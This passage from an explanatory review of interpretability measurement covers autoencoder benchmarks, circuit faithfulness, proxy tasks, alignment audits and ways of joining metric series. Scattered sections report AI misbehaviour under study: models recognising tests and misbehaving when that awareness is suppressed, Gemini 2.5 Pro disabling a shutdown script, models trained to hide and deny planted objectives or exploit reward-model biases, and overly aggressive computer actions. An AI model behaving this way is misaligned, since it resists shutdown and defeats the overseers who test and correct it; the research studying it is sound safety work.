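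If the dictionary's latents are A and B, it makes no error when only one feature is active. When both are active, as they are on half the tokens, it has to leave one out, for a squared error of 1. The average error is therefore 0.5. If the B latent is replaced with one pointing halfway between the two features, at (0.71, 0.71), the dictionary reconstructs the pair exactly. It then makes errors only on the quarter of tokens with B alone, where its best reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) and the squared error is 0.5. The average error falls to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The change cuts reconstruction error by three quarters, but the dictionary now contains one real feature instead of two.

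Larger tests also show that autoencoders can explain similar amounts of variance while recovering very different numbers of features. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in activations with 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of these three, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200 features, while the TopK design recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory that full recovery generally fails unless the true features are extremely sparse.

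*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made the planted features more realistic. Some are correlated, and some form hierarchies in which, for example, a feature for golden retrievers can fire only when the feature for dogs does. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the dictionaries have 4,096 latents. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, despite poor reconstruction.

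Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits whatever is still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, which makes the features overlap more, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit but fell for every other design. Matching Pursuit's latents also matched the true features less well. The extra freedom in choosing latents apparently let it fit the accidental overlaps.

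Planted features can also test the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench evaluations and advises against using two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores got worse as an autoencoder trained. With many latents removed, the score for spurious correlation removal was also negatively correlated with true recovery. The two evaluations are among the three metrics on which Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries do worse, so the evidence that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well now comes mainly from feature absorption.

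Success on planted features may not carry over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a linear direction, and have to guess how many features there are and how strongly they correlate. They treat their benchmark as a minimum standard, since a design that fails under these favourable assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model.

A test can also favor a method that resembles the model it is tested on. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a transformer whose MLPs keep only a few neurons active, which gives a known set of true units. Transcoders recovered these units better than autoencoders in every configuration, with a similarity to the true output directions at least 1.5 times as high. But this model's MLPs, unlike those in ordinary language models, have almost the same equation as a transcoder.

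### When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

A search for circuits usually keeps the candidate with the best faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this picks the right one. The researchers compared circuits of equal size, scoring faithfulness by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, except in a task comparing years, where they checked whether the circuit's answer was valid. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

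The group used ten small models with known mechanisms and four tasks, such as completing acronyms, for which people had already worked out circuits in pretrained language models. It first swapped connections in the known circuits, so no search method was involved. In this test, activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. Misranking occurred on all 14 tasks, in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons between edited circuits.

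Four automatic search methods then supplied the candidates. The table gives the misranking rates for the pretrained models, grouped by what replaced the rest of the network.

| Search method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

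Most of these mistakes in the first column are small. On average, the circuit with the better score agreed with the model on only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points fewer answers. Some disagreement between the score and the share of matching answers is also to be expected, because a circuit can be closer to the model's probabilities overall and still change more of the model's top answers.

Other mistakes are much worse. On one task with a known mechanism, Geng and colleagues compared the true circuit with edited versions, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The worse circuit got the better score in 72% of comparisons, even though it did about 61 points worse on average on the new prompts. A search guided by that score would have moved away from the true mechanism while appearing to make progress. Two other faithfulness formulas had similar misranking rates among the search results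 for pretrained models, so switching formulas doesn't solve the problem.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the replaced signals. A circuit's parts still take inputs from outside the circuit, and when those inputs are artificial, the circuit may score well because it happens to handle them. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 misranked pairs, which corrected 96 of the rankings, including on new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 combinations per pair, and restored signals can give a circuit information that it wouldn't compute itself. The experiment shows that the replacements contribute to misranking, but it doesn't provide a better score.

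The new-prompt test has limits too, because it also replaces signals outside the circuit, and a circuit can give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines two properties that faithfulness doesn't cover. A circuit is consistent if the same units matter across examples of a task, and specific if it matters more for that task than for others. The paper uses five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it finds the 10% of units that matter most. The task's circuit consists of the units that are in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

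The ranges below come from two methods of choosing units, integrated gradients and RelP.

| | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 27–29 points |

Circuits of large components are therefore consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of autoencoder latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent, so latents do not appear to combine the two strengths.

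Changing the method of choosing units altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The paper measures overlap as the number of units two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Circuits of large components that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

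A higher consistency score doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit captures more of what the model has learned. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published training checkpoints, consistency peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. Low specificity is also ambiguous. Of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were whole MLPs, which may do general work that every task needs. If so, the overlap reflects how the model works, and a method that found more specific circuits could be less accurate.

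### What better baselines can fix

Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves. They offer the frozen dictionaries as a standard check. If a new design clearly beats them, there is better evidence that it finds real features. Heap and colleagues likewise recommend routine comparisons with random networks, and don't claim that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned.

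Some tests already do better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the advantage of trained dictionaries over frozen ones grows to between 3.0% and 7.9% when a probe can use five latents instead of one. Trained dictionaries are also much better at controlling a known circuit that identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. Chanin found that sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable metric in the audit, though even this version separated variants of one design poorly.

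*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many such fixes are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. Treating them as a general requirement would make them easier to apply consistently. In practice, both positions imply that a progress curve should show the margin over a suitable baseline instead of the raw score. The autoencoder that scored 0.90 on interpretability beat its partly random counterpart by 0.02.

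Baselines can show when a method's score is inflated, but they can't show which of two explanations is better when both have some merit. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that several features can seem to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause. In the model with units A and B, both incomplete circuits reproduce every output, so no random network could score higher than either.

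## Practical tasks as a measure of progress

Some researchers judge an explanation of a model by what people can do with it, rather than by how well it matches the model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a finding should count for more if it leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. A method should also beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. Researchers could then use the same task to compare methods based on neurons, latents and weight subcomponents, which seems to avoid the problem of changing units.

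One example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The interpretability team calculated the difference between the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and on prompts like "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, from the model's activations while it ran. If the activations are (3, 1) for the first prompt and (1, 1) for the second, the steering vector is (2, 0), and subtracting it turns (3.5, 2) into (1.5, 2). With the steering vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate in real use, but it was clearly more informative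 than 0%.

### The argument for proxy tasks

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) why it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The paper's main example is the Sonnet case. The team recommends choosing a real goal, such as stopping future models from noticing that they are being tested, and then a proxy task that tracks the goal and can be measured on today's models. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

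The team bases its argument largely on its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity, and says it learned little in the first six months about whether dictionaries could make any activation interpretable. Zero error would have been an excellent result but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error meant.

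For Nanda and colleagues, a proxy task can be an engineering problem or a falsifiable prediction about the thing a researcher claims to understand. By that standard, OpenAI succeeded when it correctly predicted that its sparse code model would leave a bracket unclosed after a long nested list, even though nobody needed the answer.

They also warn that optimising too hard for a proxy can defeat its purpose. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that admit to themselves that they should lie, and still miss strategic deception. They recommend testing on different data and replacing a proxy once it stops tracking the goal. That is good research practice, but replacing the proxy ends the series of scores.

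Critics worry more about what kind of research the approach favors. One commenter on the post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and their team disagrees about how much of it to do. They still think most interpretability researchers do too much of it, and suggest checking after about two weeks whether a line of work is making progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability has drawbacks that simpler methods don't, so work judged against those methods continues if it outperforms them, whether or not it produces understanding.

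One of the DeepMind team's own examples supports this objection, at least as it applies to measurement. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This was a sensible way to answer the question, and it didn't require looking inside the network. A progress curve based on such tasks could therefore rise even if researchers understood no more about how networks compute.

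### Dictionaries against simple baselines

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, so the probe can use any direction in the activations. A sparse probe on a dictionary uses only a few latents, which makes it easier to see what the probe relies on.

DeepMind's team expected this to make the sparse probe more robust on unfamiliar data. They tested it on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The expectation was mostly wrong, and ordinary linear probes did better. Dictionaries also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge, and in the Sonnet 4.5 case they did not beat the simple steering vector.

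The team still saw a use for dictionaries, which had helped researchers find things nobody was looking for, such as latents that represent whether the model knows facts about a person. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that probes and steering vectors work better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, partly because labelled examples specify the concept. When the researcher doesn't know, there are no examples to train on, but a dictionary can suggest hypotheses. DeepMind cut back its dictionary research because the benefits seemed too small for the effort the field was putting in.

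*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on a larger scale, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to bring a given concept into the model's answers. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gets no credit for an answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction.

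Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with autoencoder latents scored below 0.2. A steering vector made by subtracting average activations scored slightly higher than the latents but far below prompting. Orgad and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that too few interpretability papers compare their methods with ordinary alternatives.

However, latents from the same dictionary can score much higher once someone finds a better way to use them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that choosing latents by their effect on the model's output, instead of by the texts that activate them, improved steering two- to threefold. Prompting outperforms latents on this task without explaining anything, so its lead does not show that the latents fail to describe the model.

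### Looking for a planted flaw

An audit comes closer to testing understanding. One group trains a flaw into a model, and others try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams that investigated found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

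This result suggests that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but it doesn't show how much each contributed, because the successful teams had both. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since the usual 95% interval for three successes in four attempts is about 30% to 95%.

AI agents can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same problem to an agent built from Claude, which found the root cause 13% of the time. When a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%. This increase came from organising the work differently, without any new method for looking inside the model.

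A larger benchmark, *AuditBench*, followed in 2026. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, and to deny it when asked. An agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Tools for inspecting internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model and returned its answers. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not raise the agent's success rate, possibly because the agent used them too rarely or misread their output. The agent's score therefore depends on both the quality of the tools and how well the agent uses them.

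Models were also easier to audit when they had learned the planted flaw from documents describing it than when they had learned it from demonstrations. An average over the benchmark therefore depends on its mix of the two, and nobody knows which kind of planted flaw a naturally occurring one would resemble.

### Tools that answer in words

Several newer tools skip labelling units one at a time. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training it requires questions with known answers, so researchers hide information in a prompt, record the other model's activations and ask the oracle about it. They can score the oracle by the share of questions it gets right. But it is much harder to check whether the oracle would also be right about something nobody planted, such as a secret plan.

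*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need known answers. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can check directly what an activation encodes.

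The main training score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the unexplained share. The group first trains both copies on text summaries, which gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. After the main training, the autoencoders reach 0.6–0.8. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts an unexplained share of about 0.30, or an FVE of about 0.70, for a dictionary with 16.8 million latents and 32 active. That is within the autoencoders' range, but the two results come from different models and layers, and a few paragraphs of text are not comparable with 32 active latents.

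Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so it seems possible to extrapolate the curve. If every tenfold increase in training added 0.1, for example, an autoencoder at 0.7 would need 1,000 times as many steps to reach 1. But the text could still be false at an FVE of 1, because the objective doesn't require it to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. In practice, the starting point and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text readable.

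The explanations contain some false statements. On a text about a dynasty, for example, they might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a statement that recurs on several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The group therefore reads the explanations for recurring themes and checks them in other ways.

Some of those checks are convincing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, changed related words to match, and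 used the difference between the two reconstructions as a steering vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

The group also measured how often the explanations mentioned that the model thought it was being tested. These mentions were more common for test conversations than for real ones, and became less common when the researchers made a test more realistic. This is good evidence that the measure responds to the model's suspicions, but it can't show what share of them it catches.

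Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause of a planted misalignment more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data that caused it. This result is better evidence for the method than its FVE, because the flaw was known and the comparison included agents without the tool. The tool's explanations still don't show how the model computed anything. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that a reader can't tell which part of an activation produced a given statement in an explanation.

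Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method with a more direct link to the model's mechanism. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For layer ℓ it uses the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

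Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*<sub>final,t′</sub> is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction describes how a tiny change in *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> affects *h*<sub>final,t′</sub>. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a token gives a ranked list of words.

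Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on one context. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, in which thinking of an enemy makes the word "France" more likely. Across a thousand varied prompts, that link mostly disappears, leaving something closer to a general readiness to talk about France.

Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the space of such small combinations the J-space, and they think the model uses it as a shared workspace for several kinds of reasoning. In one model trained to score well with biased reward models, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Removing a model's representations of being tested could also reveal harmful tendencies that were otherwise hidden.

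Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. Anthropic reports that Claude could still hold a normal conversation, recall simple facts and use correct grammar when researchers blocked the J-space. Even a lens that read the J-space perfectly would therefore leave most of the model's processing unexplained. The current lens also has gaps within the J-space, since it mainly finds concepts that are a single token long, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

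In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which gives less weight to activations that produce noisy estimates. Its developers judge it by how reliably it reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "France" in a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It did better than the original lens and another variant across their tests. Because the tests were the same for all three, the scores can measure progress in reading intermediate steps, but not how much of the model remains to be read.

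### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift similar to DeepMind's. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at other levels of description.

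Part of the reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other part is incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems. Anthropic needs to explain why its models acted as they did, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" at the time. OpenAI has similar needs. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, and thezvi reports that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs.

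DeepMind's team recommends letting a proxy task guide most projects. But according to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Lindsey's team has often started from a strange behaviour and explored it freely until they understood it.

Anthropic's move makes full understanding harder to forecast. Its researchers produced many of the measurements such a forecast would rely on, including those from the largest dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and the first attribution graphs. If those measurements now improve more slowly, it could be because fewer people are working on them. The move is evidence of what Anthropic considers urgent, and perhaps of how far away it thinks full decomposition is, but it doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible. Others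 still argue for full understanding as the goal.

### Why task scores don't form a continuous curve

Practical tasks make some comparisons easier. Neurons and weight subcomponents can't be measured in a common unit, but researchers can test whether either helps an agent find the same flaw in the same model. Comparing results from different years is harder.

Suppose an agent in 2025 finds 10% of planted flaws without an interpretability tool and 20% with one. A year later, a better agent finds 40% without a tool and 45% with a new one. A chart of the best results would rise from 20% to 45%, although the tool's contribution fell from 10 points to 5. To separate the agent's effect from the tool's, researchers would have to run each agent with each tool and with no tool, on the same models. The jump from 13% to 42% in Anthropic's audits shows that the agent can account for a large share of the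 gain.

The margin over a baseline can also mislead. If the agent reaches 95% by asking the model clever questions, no tool can add more than 5 points. The benchmark then needs flaws that are harder to find, and a new series starts from a lower score. The margin can also grow because models change. Reading a model's written reasoning was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, but it will explain less about models that reason silently, so interpretability tools could gain a larger lead over reading without improving.

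Real tasks sometimes lack a known right answer, which makes it hard to express progress as a percentage. Anthropic used a linear probe on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, and found signs that it recognised a test 8–17% of the time. Suppressing the relevant representation modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. As Astral Codex Ten notes, nobody can tell from this whether the suppression removed 1% of the model's awareness of being tested or all of it.

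One finding from the same model was useful but incomplete. Anthropic identified dictionary latents for security risks and unsafe code that were active when the model took overly aggressive actions on its computer. Blocking them made the model more aggressive, although it had seemed an obvious remedy. The latents had apparently helped the model detect dangerous actions and refrain from them. The labels were accurate and helped the researchers form a hypothesis, but they were misleading about the effect of switching the latents off.

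An audit can succeed completely while most of the model remains unexplained. Finding a planted bias may require understanding only a handful of latents, or just finding a suspicious document in the training data. A team that found the planted flaw in all 56 models of *AuditBench* would have good evidence that it could find flaws of the 14 kinds the benchmark covers, but it would score 100% even if every model also had a flaw that nobody had planted.

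## Joining measurements and forecasting from them

A series of task scores ends when the task becomes too easy, and a series of reconstruction errors ends when researchers change the unit of analysis. Statisticians who track prices or school results face similar breaks and have methods for joining an old series to a new one. Each method depends on assumptions that interpretability scores may not meet.

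### Linking by ratio and by difference

Suppose metric A rises from 20 to 40, and researchers then switch to metric B. They measure both at the switch, and B reads 10. A year later, B reads 20. Linking by ratio assumes that a point of B is always worth four points of A, because 40 / 10 = 4, so the new result is 80 on A's scale. Linking by difference assumes that A always reads 30 points higher than B, so the new result is 50. The last year's progress on A's scale is therefore either 40 points or 10, depending on the method.

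Official price statistics use the ratio. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Index review methodology* describes chain-linking as rescaling one of two indexes so that both have the same value in a period they share. This works if the two indexes would have moved in proportion. With percentages, it can give impossible results, such as a linked value of 120% on A's scale if B later reached 30%.

Linking by ratio and linking by difference can both fail, as they do when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A reading of 10°C is 50°F. When the temperature rises to 20°C, linking by ratio gives 100°F and linking by difference gives 60°F, but the right answer is 68°F. The two scales have different zeros and different sizes of degree, so finding the conversion takes readings on both scales at two different temperatures.

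Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, sets out the usual distinction between types of scale. An ordinal scale only ranks things. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, and a ratio scale, such as length, adds a natural zero. Linking by ratio makes sense for two ratio scales that measure the same thing, while linking by difference needs steps of the same size on both scales. Nobody has shown that most interpretability scores are more than ordinal, so a rise in detection accuracy from 70% to 80% may represent much more new understanding than a rise from 80% to 90%, or much less.

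A conversion also works only if both instruments measure the same thing, as two thermometers do. Dorans (2014), in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, explains that two test scores can be equated only if they measure the same dimension, though it may be a complex one. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) adds that the tests should have similar content, difficulty and reliability. Researchers can still predict one score from another without these conditions, but predicting score B from score A and then A from the predicted B doesn't return the original score. Even prediction would be poor between reconstruction error and the separation of concepts, given how badly the loss-recovered metric predicted the other scores in SAEBench.

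Links between measurements can also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the states' own tests than on a national assessment with no consequences attached. The National Research Council suggests that teaching gradually adapted to the state tests, which made them easier for each new group of pupils. A conversion between state and national scores calculated in the first year would then overstate later progress. Interpretability researchers often train a method directly on the score they report, so links between their measurements could go out of date much faster.

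In the early 1970s, an American study linked scores on eight reading tests using data from about 200,000 pupils. It is still a good example of how to link measurements, but the tests had changed so much that it was obsolete by the time it came out. A study linking measurements based on neurons, latents and weight subcomponents could also be obsolete by publication unless the field kept using the same methods for a few years.

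### The price of light and the stitching of benchmarks

Another way to join a series is to measure what a technology provides instead of the technology itself. The economist Nordhaus (1994) did this for lighting in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*. People have bought wood, candles, lamp oil and electric bulbs, all to get light. He estimated the price of a fixed amount of light over the centuries and compared it with a traditional price index. Since the early 19th century, the traditional method had overstated price growth by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

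Nordhaus burned wood and sesame oil himself and measured the light with a meter. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood produced 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, 60 hours of work paid for 52 years of light from such a bulb. A later British study, *Seven centuries of energy services*, also priced lighting itself and found that it cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800.

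The method assumes that the service stays the same and that one instrument can measure it for every technology. It also leaves out other differences, such as the heat from a wood fire or the smell of tallow candles. These are reasonable simplifications for light, since a lumen from a candle is the same as a lumen from a bulb. Interpretability has no obvious equivalent of the lumen. Finding a hidden flaw is a useful service, but its difficulty depends on the flaw, the model and the agent searching for it, so one flaw found in 2024 and one found in 2026 are not equal amounts of that service.

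AI researchers have the same trouble measuring the abilities of models, because benchmarks soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks by using models that had taken several of them. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models with the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model *m*, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>b</sub> sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If α<sub>b</sub> is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One more unit of capability raises this to 73%, and three more units raise it to 95%.

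The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The gap of 1.05 can be compared with other gaps, but saying that GPT-5 is 66% more capable would be meaningless, because moving the zero would change that percentage.

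The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities. This is roughly true, though Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The method also needs plenty of overlap between the benchmarks used to test different models, so Ho and colleagues dropped models tested on three or fewer.

Researchers could combine interpretability metrics by treating each method as a test-taker and each metric as a benchmark. SAEBench provides the overlap this requires for sparse autoencoders, with more than 200 of them tested on the same metrics. But larger dictionaries did better on some of those metrics and worse on others, so a single number would describe them badly. VPD lacks such overlap because hardly anyone has tested it alongside other methods. A formula for combining the metrics would also need a term for the model under study,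 since the same method scores differently on Pythia and Gemma.

Even a curve that fits the data well would have limits as a forecast. Frontier capabilities rose by about 0.55 units a year, but extending that trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. Such changes in method have been more frequent in interpretability. A sudden bend in the curve is also weak evidence of acceleration. In the group's simulations of steady progress, its procedure for detecting acceleration gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

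A more basic problem is that the capability scale has no upper limit. A similar scale for interpretability could show that methods were improving, and perhaps how fast, but no score on it would mean that a model was fully understood.

### Pretraining compute recovered

Pretraining compute recovered has a maximum score of 100%, which means that the decomposed model predicts text as well as the finished original. To calculate the score, researchers measure the decomposed model's loss and find how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. Any method that produces a working replacement for the model can be scored this way, whatever units it divides the model into.

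Bushnaq and colleagues report both loss and compute recovered for VPD. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Compute recovered | Points lost per 0.01 of extra loss, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | — |
| All, fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% | 17.6 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% | 4.6 |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 1.5 |
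| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 0.5 |

The scale is very steep near the top because the last part of training uses a lot of compute for a small improvement in loss. An extra loss of 0.01 lowers the typical probability of the right token by only about 1%, but it lowers the score by 17.6 points. That figure is approximate because both losses are rounded, so the real gap between them could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02.

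The choice of scale therefore matters for a forecast. Suppose these rows were successive methods instead of different masks on one decomposition. Moving from the bottom row to the random masks would close 58% of the gap in loss but raise compute recovered by only 19 points. A forecaster would think the work was more than half done if they used loss, but barely started if they used compute. If full understanding required recovering 90% of the compute, the loss would have to be within about 0.01 of the original.

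OpenAI's autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered about 10% of GPT-4's compute when it replaced the activations at a single layer. VPD recovered between 8% and 27% of a small model's compute while decomposing every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD's result compares favourably, but that the comparison assumes the two models were about equally compute-optimal, meaning that they used their training compute with similar efficiency.

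In a hypothetical example, two models finish training with a loss 1.0 above the lowest possible, and decomposing either one adds 0.1 to its loss. Excess loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.1 for the first model and −0.05 for the second, so the second has a flatter training curve. The same increase in loss is therefore equivalent to cutting the first model's training compute to 39% of the original and the second's to 15%.

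The two experiments also changed their models in different ways. The autoencoder reconstructed GPT-4's residual stream at one layer and left the other layers intact. VPD removed parts of 24 weight matrices but did not force the residual stream through a dictionary. VPD's upper figure of 27% comes from random masks, which leave unneeded subcomponents about half on and have no equivalent in the autoencoder experiment. Nobody knows what GPT-4 would score if autoencoders replaced every layer, though errors would probably accumulate. The 10% and 27% figures therefore can't be two points on one curve. To get two such points, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same model and replace the same parts.

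A high score would also not show that anyone understood the model. VPD recovers 82.4% with all its subcomponents on, simply because they add up to nearly the original weights. Compute recovered is a useful check on how much a replacement loses, but it needs a second measure of how hard the replacement is to understand.

### Description length

Description length tries to provide that second measure. The idea is that a good explanation is short and leaves little to correct. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write the total, in simplified notation, as

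$$L(\text{model}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{model} \mid \text{explanation})$$

*L* is a length in bits. The first term on the right is the complexity of the explanation. The second is the extra information needed to recover the model's behaviour from the explanation, so it is smaller when the explanation is more faithful. The group recommends fixing a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the simplest explanation that reaches it.

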